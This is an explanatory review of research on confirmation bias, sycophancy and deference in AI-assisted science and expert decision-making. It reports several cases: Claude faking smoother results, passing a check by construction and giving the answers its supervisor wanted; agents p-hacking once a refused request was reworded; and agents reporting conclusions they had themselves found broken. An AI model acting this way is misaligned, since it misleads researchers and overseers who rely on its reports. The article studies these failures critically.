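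In Birge's account, some physicists stopped correcting their speed-of-light measurements too early, but the faults they fixed were real. Claude's adjustments often corrected nothing, so they were closer to fabrication than to uneven checking. A supervisor who examined only the strange results would have had little reason to examine the later plots.

Schwartz writes that Claude faked results and hoped he wouldn't notice, but Claude's motive can't be determined from the record. It may have been trying to finish the task, or to give Schwartz what he seemed to want. He reports that when he pressed Claude to think hard about something, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want even if it couldn't justify it, which is sycophancy. One project also can't show how often AI errors lean towards the expected answer. A better test is to give AI analysts the same data but opposite beliefs about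 it.

### What exposed the errors

Schwartz found many of the problems by reading the draft section by section and asking where each formula came from. This turned up forgotten passages, repetitions, and guesses presented as derivations. In one line, Claude asserted how soft radiation changes C without deriving it. When Schwartz told Claude to start from scratch, it got a different answer.

Schwartz also made Claude run the standard checks in his field. One tested whether the prediction depended on an arbitrary energy scale used in the calculation. Another tested whether the formula matched the ordinary approximation when the extra terms were switched off. Every check revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude could do each one in about five minutes, whereas a student who didn't know how might take two weeks. But he had to tell Claude which checks to run.

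A check can also pass for the wrong reason. At one point Claude simplified the code so that it multiplied the known approximation by a correction factor. When that factor was 1, the code reproduced the approximation automatically, so the match did not test whether the physics was right. Claude admitted that it had cheated only after hours of debugging.

Schwartz asked GPT and Gemini to check Claude's detailed working before he went through it himself. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. He took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard recipe for removing the infinities that appear in such calculations, or resolve a leftover logarithm of 4π. The models were probably trained on much of the same material, so their agreement was weaker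 evidence than agreement among three people trained in different ways.

Asking Claude to check its own work helped less. It tended to find one error and stop, so Schwartz recommends repeating the request until it finds no new errors. But Claude had already stopped finding them once while the uncertainty band was still faulty and the central formula was wrong.

Some errors remained after all this checking. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), the final paper, gives the same product of two jet directions as 3 in its main text and 3/2 in an appendix. It also attributes a jet's effect on C to its in-plane spread, then correctly states a few lines later that only out-of-plane spread matters. Neither error seems to affect the final formulas, and nobody appears to have published a correction.

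### The correct plot looked much the same

Schwartz says that the final plot looks similar to the faulty one but is actually correct. The two versions of the paper also had much else in common:

| | Faulty draft | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients compared with the simulation | Agree | The same coefficients, which agree |
| Stated uncertainty near C = 3/4 | About 15–20% | About 15–20% |
| Hard scale varied in the resummed calculation | No | Yes |
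| Jet parts of the central formula | Copied from earlier work | Newly derived |
| Behaviour at C = 3/4 | Described as smooth | A small jump remains |

A reader who looked only at the plots and the stated uncertainty would have had little reason to prefer the final paper, and the clearest visible difference might even have counted against it. Claude had adjusted the earlier curve to make it look smoother, whereas *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* reports that its curve isn't quite continuous at 3/4 and that the jump is well within the uncertainty.

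The faulty plot therefore did not look very different from the correct one. But Schwartz could not have known that until he did the calculation properly, and the draft's formula would have misled anyone who used it for another problem.

### How far one project can be trusted

Schwartz chose the kind of problem he would give a second-year graduate student, with an established method and steps he could check. He had also helped write the paper from which Claude copied the jet parts, so few people were better placed to notice that those parts didn't belong. A scientist working outside their own field might have accepted the first draft. But the literature already described what the answer should look like, which gave Claude an unusually clear target to imitate. A more open question would give a model less to imitate, but it would also make the model's work harder to check.

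Nobody repeated the project with another supervisor or measured how many errors remained. Anthropic has also replaced Opus 4.5 with more capable models, so the case is a poor guide to how often current ones behave this way.

Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, notes that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", since his essay appeared on Anthropic's website and in it he urged readers to buy a subscription. That bias is a good reason to doubt the essay's more enthusiastic claims, but it makes the long list of Claude's failures more believable. Natelson, also a physicist, adds that AI tools work best in well-explored areas, and that a colleague found them much less effective on less familiar problems. A reader commenting on the post asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before finding one that worked, but his essay describes only this one.

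In the Stockholm talk *Confirmation bias in AI experimentation*, Wierda (2026) cites the essay as an example of a model fudging numbers to make results look good. Wierda also warns that people judge AI by comparisons that never took place. After spending ten minutes getting a chatbot to write some code, an enthusiast may say the job would have taken half an hour without it, while a sceptic may say five minutes. Schwartz's estimate that Claude made his research ten times faster is open to the same objection, because nobody did this calculation without AI.

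Newer systems seem to need less supervision. The physics blog 4gravitons describes a project in which Claude Science, a more recent Anthropic product, took a significant next step in an existing line of theoretical research for about $1,000 without much guidance. Another group reached most of the same result at around the same time with far less help from AI. Agreement with a second group is much better evidence that a result is correct than a convincing plot is, but most projects won't have a second group's result to compare with. If the AI needs little guidance, the physicist in charge may have fewer reasons to read its working.

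That reading depends on expertise, which physicists have traditionally gained by making mistakes on student projects like this one. In *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't*, 4gravitons argues that the main purpose of such projects is to train the student, so an AI that needs a student's level of supervision isn't very useful. If supervisors give these projects to AI anyway, fewer physicists may learn to recognise a formula that looks natural but is wrong.

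## AI analysts given opposite beliefs about the same data

Schwartz thought Claude sometimes gave him the answer he seemed to want, but nobody reran his project with a supervisor who wanted a different answer. Miao and colleagues made that kind of comparison for data analysis by giving AI agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs about the answer. Any consistent difference between the two groups' results had to come from the belief.

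They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. On immigration and coffee, the two sides believed in opposite effects. On the other two questions, one side believed in an effect and the other doubted it existed.

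Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and read a short paragraph stating its belief. The anti-immigration version, for example, described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration generally undermines support for redistribution. Every agent also received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result.

Twenty agents worked on each side of each question. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results when it planned the next round. It then picked one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

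### The size of the gap

The immigration data came from surveys of about 152,000 people between 1985 and 2016. The agents estimated how much the probability of supporting government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Pro-immigration agents tended to report that support rose, while anti-immigration agents tended to report that it fell. On average, their estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points.

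Forty-two human teams with known views on immigration had already analysed the same surveys, and the results of their two camps differed by 0.028. Giving AI agents opposite beliefs in a paragraph of text produced a gap about 72% as large. On the other three questions, the agents' results also differed in the direction of their beliefs.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real link with people's attitudes. The two sides still disagreed by 0.008 on average, and did so far too consistently for chance to explain. Because the correct answer was now roughly zero, this gap must have come from the agents' choices. It was less than half the size of the gap on the real data, probably because the real data contained stronger patterns for each side to find.

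The AI camps differed even more in how certain their results looked. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as statistically significant. The two AI camps' average Z-statistics were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

### From the first round to the final choice

In the first round, the two sides got nearly the same results on all four questions. The gap then widened from round to round, as each agent looked at its results and decided what to try next. Miao and colleagues divided the growth of the gap into two parts:

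- Exploration: average gap in round 10 − average gap in round 1
- Selection: gap between the chosen findings − average gap in round 10

Selection and exploration were both substantial on every question. Selection resembles p-hacking. Exploration is closer to asymmetric scrutiny, and the notes of two agents show how it can happen.

Both agents fitted simple regressions that pooled people from all the countries, and both got slightly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded these as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent described them as small and mostly non-significant, wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", and decided to add controls for country and survey year.

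The objection is sound because countries with many immigrants differ from others in wealth, history and much else, so a simple comparison may reveal little about immigration. But the objection applied equally to the anti-immigration agent's estimates, and that agent doesn't raise it in its quoted notes. Each agent's reasoning would look sensible to someone who read only that agent's notes.

The pro-immigration agent had no obvious reason to expect the extra controls to give it a more favorable estimate. Across all the specifications, controlling for country made a positive estimate somewhat less likely. The agent seems to have reacted to an unwelcome number by looking for something wrong with it, as Dunbar's molecular biologists did when an experiment surprised them. However, Miao and colleagues picked these two sets of notes to illustrate the pattern, so we can't tell from them how often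 agents reasoned this way.

The records of all the specifications are better evidence. The choice of how to measure immigration mattered most. Specifications based on the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those based on the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Both measures are reasonable, but the pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using flows. More generally, the more a choice favoured positive results, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to use it compared with their opponents.

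### Selective analyses and mistaken ones

The gaps above do not necessarily reflect mistakes by the agents, because they come only from analyses that passed a check for serious errors. Miao and colleagues had a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judge whether each of the 160 chosen analyses contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of them (86%), and the pass rates of the two sides did not differ significantly. People with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

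These pass rates are less informative than they look. The reviewers saw a summary of each specification but not the code, so they could easily have missed a mistake like the 99s in the World Bank test. Another AI agent had also fixed problems with the statistical inference in the final scripts before the review.

The reviewers often disagreed too. The AI and the human majority reached the same verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%). If the AI also passed 86% of this sample, they would have agreed about as often by passing analyses at random, each at its own rate. The reviews are fairly good evidence that most of the specifications were defensible, but poor evidence about which ones weren't.

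*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes false findings caused by an analyst's lack of skill from those shaped by something other than the evidence. Checking the code can fix the first kind, but it does little about an agent that ran 100 sound specifications and reported one that suited its belief, because the reported code works. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, to show how unusual such a result is among the analyses an agent could have run.

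On the scrambled data, a confident finding in either direction would be wrong even if the analysis contained no mistake. Results from the real surveys are harder to judge, because nobody knows the true effect and agents given opposite beliefs sometimes measured different things. The experiment shows that agents tend to make choices that favor the belief in their prompt. It did not test whether their coding mistakes, such as misreading a unit or merging the wrong files, also favor that belief.

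### A larger study that found a smaller effect

Bertran and colleagues also varied what they told agents to believe, and found that it made only a modest difference. Their three datasets concerned whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, how AI assistance affects the time programmers take, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to the ideology they profess. Each agent judged whether the data supported a hypothesis. Some prompts described the hypothesis as plausible, some described it as implausible, and others were neutral. The researchers told two further groups of agents to look for confirmation, and openly encouraged one of these groups to p-hack.

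Those instructions had a large effect. Agents given the strongest ones declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents who had read that it was implausible, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Agents given opposite beliefs but no instruction to seek confirmation differed only modestly. On the football and programming data, their p-values were largely indistinguishable from those of the neutral agents.

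An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). It rejected more than half of the runs by agents told to seek confirmation, which narrowed the differences between the groups but didn't remove them. It rejected 21% of the runs by sceptical agents and 22% of those by optimistic ones, so a stated belief didn't seem to make agents more likely to produce an unacceptable analysis. But similar rejection rates can't show whether the rejected analyses leaned towards the agents' beliefs.

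In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent simply got the direction of its result backwards, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when its own estimate contradicted it. The auditor didn't reliably catch these errors, so Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a program that compared the sign of each estimate with the hypothesis.

The two studies differed in several ways that might explain their results:

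| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 in a repeat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B |
| Quantity to estimate | Chosen by the agent, but fixed in a repeat | Fixed |
| Number of specifications | 100, over ten rounds | Left to the agent |
| Reminders of the agent's perspective | In every round | None between rounds, as there were no set rounds |
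| Main outcome | Size of the estimate | Whether the data supported the hypothesis |
| Effect of a stated belief | A clear gap on all four questions | Modest |

Fixing the quantity that agents estimate is probably not the reason. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap when they repeated the immigration experiment and had every agent estimate the effect of the existing immigrant population on one combined welfare score. They also found a gap with GPT-5.4, so the effect isn't limited to Claude. The other study used older models, which may have mattered, but nobody seems to have tried both designs on the same model.

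The ten rounds are a better explanation. Agents given opposite beliefs about immigration got nearly the same results in round one, so an experiment that ended there would have found little effect too. But each agent had nine more chances to react to its results, with a reminder of its perspective each time, and then had to choose one specification out of 100. Bertran and colleagues' agents could try several specifications but didn't have to. This explanation fits both sets of results, though neither study tested it by changing the number of rounds or leaving out the reminders.

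The topics may have mattered as well. A prompt that describes someone's politics may influence a model more than one that describes a hypothesis about red cards as plausible. The football findings are also well known, so a model may reproduce the published answer regardless of the prompt.

Studies of human researchers have disagreed in a similar way. Bertran and colleagues cite two projects in which researchers' beliefs had little connection with their results. One of these projects used the immigration surveys in which a later analysis found the gap of 0.028. The apparent size of the effect of belief may depend on how one classifies the researchers and which of their results one compares.

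Someone who mentions an expectation once and takes the first answer may therefore get only a slightly biased analysis. A researcher who spends an afternoon repeatedly asking an agent for another version is much closer to the ten-round experiment. Bertran and colleagues also expect explicit or repeated encouragement to influence conclusions much more than a passing remark would.

### When the user asks for a particular kind of answer

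*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes how Samuel Asher and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, under pressure in February 2026. The agents analysed four published political science datasets whose original results were at or near zero. Their estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and when the researchers asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. When the researchers reworded the request, the agents complied and searched for larger estimates. They inflated their estimates most where the study's design allowed the most choices in the analysis.

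In a simpler test, Balani and Panda gave an unnamed model a short summary of some statistical results and asked what the results showed. One of the four summaries described a genuine effect, and another described an apparent effect that disappeared after a control for the length of the responses. The third came from a study large enough to show that there was no meaningful effect, and the fourth from a study too small to tell. The prompt asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a harshly critical one, or the strongest case for a meaningful finding. The model answered each combination of summary and prompt 30 times, and another model compared its 480 answers with the correct interpretations.

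The table shows how often the model drew a factually wrong conclusion:

| What the data showed | Neutral | Honest | Harshly critical | Strongest positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When the prompt asked for harsh criticism of a genuine effect, the model raised objections, such as to the sample size and to how uniform the effects were, and concluded that the effect was doubtful. These errors were in the direction the user had asked for.

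The 100% in the bottom row is more surprising. The user had asked for the strongest positive case, but most of the wrong answers were too confident that there was no effect, when the study was too small to tell. Only 5 of the 480 answers made a result look better than it was. Pressure made this model much less accurate, but its errors didn't always favour what the user wanted.

The model repeatedly received the same four summaries, so the percentages may reflect quirks of those numbers. The prompts also included instructions on what to look for, which is different from mentioning what the user expects to find.

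The blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (Vaughan, 2026) reports second-hand results from a test that comes closer to giving the AI a stated expectation. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, an agent judges whether social science findings can be reproduced. When the prompt favoured confirmation, Codex's accuracy on the reproducible findings rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, but the share of non-reproducible findings it caught fell from 90% to 60%. If the figures are right, a hint about the expected answer can make an AI checker much worse at catching findings that can't be reproduced.

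### What agents do with contrary evidence

An agent can also favour a hypothesis without any hint from a user. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" may test 8, 10 and 12 and learn very little. Testing 1, 2 and 3 is more useful, because that set breaks the suspected rule but fits Wason's, which was that the numbers increased.

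Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a similar task to eleven models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. All of them proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that broke it. This strategy can expose a wrong guess when the true rule is narrower, because a set that fits the guess can still break the rule. But models that tested more sets that broke their guess found the rule more often. When prompts encouraged such tests, the average success rate of the models with extended reasoning rose from 42% to 56%.

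Finding contrary evidence doesn't help if the model keeps its answer anyway. In *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), nine models solved logic puzzles about made-up objects, answering a question again each time they learned a new fact. On puzzles about general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right after only 3.5% of the facts that should have changed its answer from yes to no. Its accuracy was about 94 percentage points higher after facts that supported its answer. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the contrary facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer after only 20% of them.

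In one model, Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning shrank the drop in performance on contrary facts from 67 points to about one. These puzzles are far simpler than a data analysis, where a model has to work out for itself whether a result counts against its hypothesis.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, such as identifying the metals in a solution or the structure of a molecule. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In a sample of these runs, Claude labelled each step as, for example, proposing, testing or revising a hypothesis.

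In 68% of the sampled runs, the agent gathered evidence and then carried on without using it. A contradictory test result led it to revise a belief in only 26% of runs. This looks very different from the immunology laboratory that Baker studied, where unexpected results took up most of the discussion.

But the 68% includes evidence of every kind, so it can't show that agents discard unwelcome evidence in particular. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a set procedure, where an agent often has no hypothesis to revise. No human scientists did the same tasks for comparison, either. The figures show careless reasoning more clearly than biased reasoning. Even so, an agent that never revises its hypothesis will confirm what the user expected if the hypothesis came from the user.

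In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight combinations of model and software each attempted 100 research tasks, from planning a study to writing a report and reviewing it. An AI judge examined the reports along with the code, data and logs. It classified 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%) as cases in which the agent identified a critical problem during its own review but still reported the same conclusion.

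One agent had to test whether a simple, interpretable model could predict a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review, the agent wrote that the comparison model was almost certainly broken and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simpler comparison with a single line of code, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

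The agent had found the problem itself, but readers had to go past the abstract to learn about it. The broken comparison made the simple model look successful, which suited a study of whether simple models could win. One case isn't enough to tell whether the agent would have corrected a fault that made the simple model lose.

The 82.5% may be somewhat too high or too low, because it depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't report how well it recognised this failure. The agents also had limited time and computing power, so some may have found the problem too late to fix it.

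Stronger models did better in some respects. The judge recorded about 14 kinds of failure per run for Opus 4.8 and 18 for Qwen3.7-Max, the worst performer. It found invented results in three of Opus 4.8's 100 runs, compared with 36 of Qwen3.7-Max's. But overstating results while hiding negative ones was among the ten most common failures for every model.

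## Experts shown AI output that agrees or disagrees with them

A person normally decides whether to use an AI analyst's result. If the result contradicts what they expected, they may suspect a mistake and look for it, as Dunbar's molecular biologists did. Most of the missed errors would then be ones that gave the expected answer. But the person may instead trust the AI over their own judgment, which would be automation bias. They would then also miss errors that gave unexpected answers.

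Experiments have found some evidence for both reactions.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually judge it by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

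Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real program that did very well on about half the images and made large errors on some of the others. Rosbach and colleagues focused on cases where the expert's final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points.

They first found that an expert's final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's for every point of initial disagreement. Someone who treated all advice alike would produce the same pattern, so it does not by itself show confirmation bias. A pathologist who always moved 40% of the way towards the AI's estimate would end up 6 points from it after a 10-point disagreement and 18 points from it after a 30-point one.

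Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also estimated how much weight the experts gave to each number:

| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |

The first column shows cases where the expert and the AI had both made a mistake in the same direction. In these cases, the experts gave the AI more weight and felt surer of their answers.

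The weights are less reliable than they look. When the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate are close together, it is hard to tell which one the expert is following. The first column also includes only cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, while the second has no such restriction. The AI's agreement wasn't randomly assigned either, so the experts may have felt more confident about some images for other reasons. The experiment suggests that experts treat advice differently when it agrees with them, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is. When the AI disagreed, the experts still gave its estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate.

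#### The effect of a countdown

For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. They could still answer after the countdown ended. Rosbach and colleagues expected the time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the figure, 0.61 overall, was lower with the countdown (0.56) than without it (0.65). On a separate scale, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, the experts' average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it.

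Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias replaced confirmation bias when the experts had to hurry. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that hurrying made experts move further towards any AI recommendation, about 44% of the way instead of 35%. The comparison used only the first method, which can't distinguish unequal treatment from a general change in trust, so it doesn't show that confirmation bias became weaker.

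Either way, the result suggests that hurried people may check all results less, not only the ones that look right. This fits with an earlier experiment, cited in a 2026 study of self-diagnosis, in which people with 25 seconds to decide disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often than people with 10.

### Two mistakes that agree

Rosbach and colleagues took the term "false confirmation" from Rosenbacke, who studied medical professionals using an AI to assess the risk that a patient's ear infections would return. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, almost none of the physicians changed a wrong decision after the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

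Although two-thirds is a large share, the AI did not necessarily cause those errors. The physicians made their mistakes before they saw the advice, and most would presumably have kept them without it. A second opinion that matches a person's own gives them no new reason to change their mind. Agreement is more likely to do harm by making a doctor confident enough to skip a test or a conversation with a colleague that would have exposed the mistake.

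Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan (2024) found a similar preference in mental health. Professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a description of a patient, then saw a mock AI recommendation. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. Psychologists who considered themselves more expert were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match.

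*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists rated AI-generated ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel, when the ideas resembled their own work. These ratings may reflect sound judgment rather than bias, because an idea that resembles a successful scientist's work may well be more feasible.

### Separating confirmation bias from deference

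In most of these studies, it is hard to tell whether people trusted the AI because it agreed with them or would have trusted it anyway. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *What's the Difference?*, a study of 81 people who were not required to have medical training. Each person read eight short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three possible diagnoses for each and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation and chose again. The recommendation agreed with their first choice in four randomly chosen cases and disagreed in the other four.

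| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before the advice | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after the advice | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time to decide again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The recordings used either a human-like voice or a machine-like one, and this made no detectable difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain the first row, because people who just followed the AI would switch when it disagreed and not when it agreed. They base their case for confirmation bias on the confidence ratings. Agreement raised confidence by almost a point, while disagreement barely lowered it. They argue that if people had weighed both kinds of advice equally, confidence would have fallen after disagreement about as much as it rose after agreement.

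This argument is weaker than it seems, because people who switched were rating a different diagnosis the second time. Suppose someone gives their first choice a 50% chance of being right and the other two options 30% and 20%. They think the AI is right 60% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name either wrong answer. If the AI agrees with them, the probability of their first choice should become

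(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 75%

If the AI names the second option, the same calculation gives that option a probability of about 56%, so they should switch to it. Their confidence in the answer they now hold is 25 percentage points higher after agreement and 6 points higher after disagreement, even though they treat the AI as equally reliable in both cases. Similarly, the participants who switched rated their new diagnosis 0.24 points higher than their old one.

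The people who kept their diagnosis after the AI disagreed are better evidence of confirmation bias, because their confidence fell by only 0.36 points. When the researchers excluded all cases where people switched their diagnosis, the gap between agreement and disagreement was still about one point. But people who kept their diagnosis probably already trusted the AI less, whereas the figure for agreement includes people who trusted it a lot. Some confirmation bias seems likely, but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate it from differences in trust.

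People took three seconds longer after the AI disagreed with them, which suggests that they thought harder about it. However, they could inspect only the symptom description and the AI's short explanation, and the researchers never scored any diagnosis as correct. The participants were also mostly young laypeople judging invented cases, so they may have given up their first guesses more easily than specialists would.

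### An agent that argued for a randomly chosen option

The strongest evidence that experts defer to AI comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, a data analysis experiment published by Anthropic in October 2026. Its 50 participants practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended either extending the programme to all the cooperative's farms or ending it.

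On the way they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two reasonable options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measuring productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- comparing farms by adjusting for their differences or by looking at how each group changed over time
- estimating the effect for all the cooperative's members or only for those that had enrolled
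- counting every farm equally or giving more weight to those that produced more

One coin flip decided which option the agent would favour each time, and another decided which recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for its side, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

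They chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% that chance would give. The main estimates were:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option in the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that didn't fit one's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |

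The last two estimates are very uncertain, with p-values that imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −1 to 35 points and −5 to 51 points. The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

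KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, notes that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results. Almost any sensible analysis would find an effect as large as 86% against 50%, so the late registration matters little for that result, but it is another reason for caution about the final recommendation.

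#### People who already had an opinion

The 86% includes many decisions about which the participants had no expectation, so the agent had nothing to contradict. According to KIberblick, the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

People who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them. This was 53 points more than when it agreed, so about 7% must have switched after agreement. People in this group therefore ended up with the agent's option about 93% of the time when it agreed with them and 60% of the time when it didn't. Even in this experiment, which found the most deference among experts, people were considerably more likely to end up with the agent's option if it matched what they already thought.

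That comparison is based on few decisions. Fifty people making four decisions each gives 200, and if participants spoke first in at most 23% of them, that is no more than about 46 decisions. The agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those. The effect is too large to dismiss as chance, but the 60% figure could easily be off by a fair amount.

#### What the participants thought had happened

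When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half (52%) considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. People who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

The participants may not have been deceiving themselves. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and a person can sincerely adopt an argument they find convincing. But a supervisor who asked them why they had chosen a method would have been unlikely to learn where the reason came from.

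The agent's instructions also made it more one-sided than an ordinary assistant might be, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. But when the researchers ran an agent with no assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of its runs. Different teams using that model could therefore make the same choices and treat their matching results as independent confirmation.

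### Checking or deferring

These experiments differ in many ways, so comparing them can only suggest why people resist an AI in one case and follow it in another. It probably matters how sure people were before they saw the AI's output. The analysts in Anthropic's trial knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and many hadn't formed a view before they saw the agent's. The pathologists knew their task well and had already given their own estimate. A researcher who has spent years on a hypothesis is likely to have a much firmer expectation than either group, and may be quicker to suspect that the AI is wrong.

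Expertise gives limited protection against AI influence. In Anthropic's trial, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which experts labelling dividing cells failed to reject many false labels that researchers had deliberately added. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, writes that warning people that an AI is biased doesn't make them better at avoiding its influence.

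A small study found more benefit from expertise when people had to do a whole analysis. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less of the test. Skill may help most when there is a definite mistake to find and the person is willing to spend time looking for it.

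In Anthropic's trial, participants later repeated the agent's arguments as reasons for their choices. But in another study that Rosbach and colleagues describe, clinicians deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 used an AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made. They didn't abandon those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. Whether a good explanation persuades people or only reassures them may depend on whether they have already decided.

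#### Facts and judgement calls

The type of question may matter even more. An image contains a specific percentage of tumour cells, so if an expert and an AI give very different figures, at least one is wrong and it makes sense to look for the error. But there is no single correct answer to whether farms should be counted equally or by their output. Both options are defensible, so an analyst with no strong preference loses little by taking the agent's advice.

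Anthropic's trial therefore can't show that experts would accept a mistake in the code just as readily. It is closer to the experiment by Miao and colleagues, which involved choosing among defensible specifications. Someone who checks only for errors would find nothing wrong with such choices, but together they can change the conclusion.

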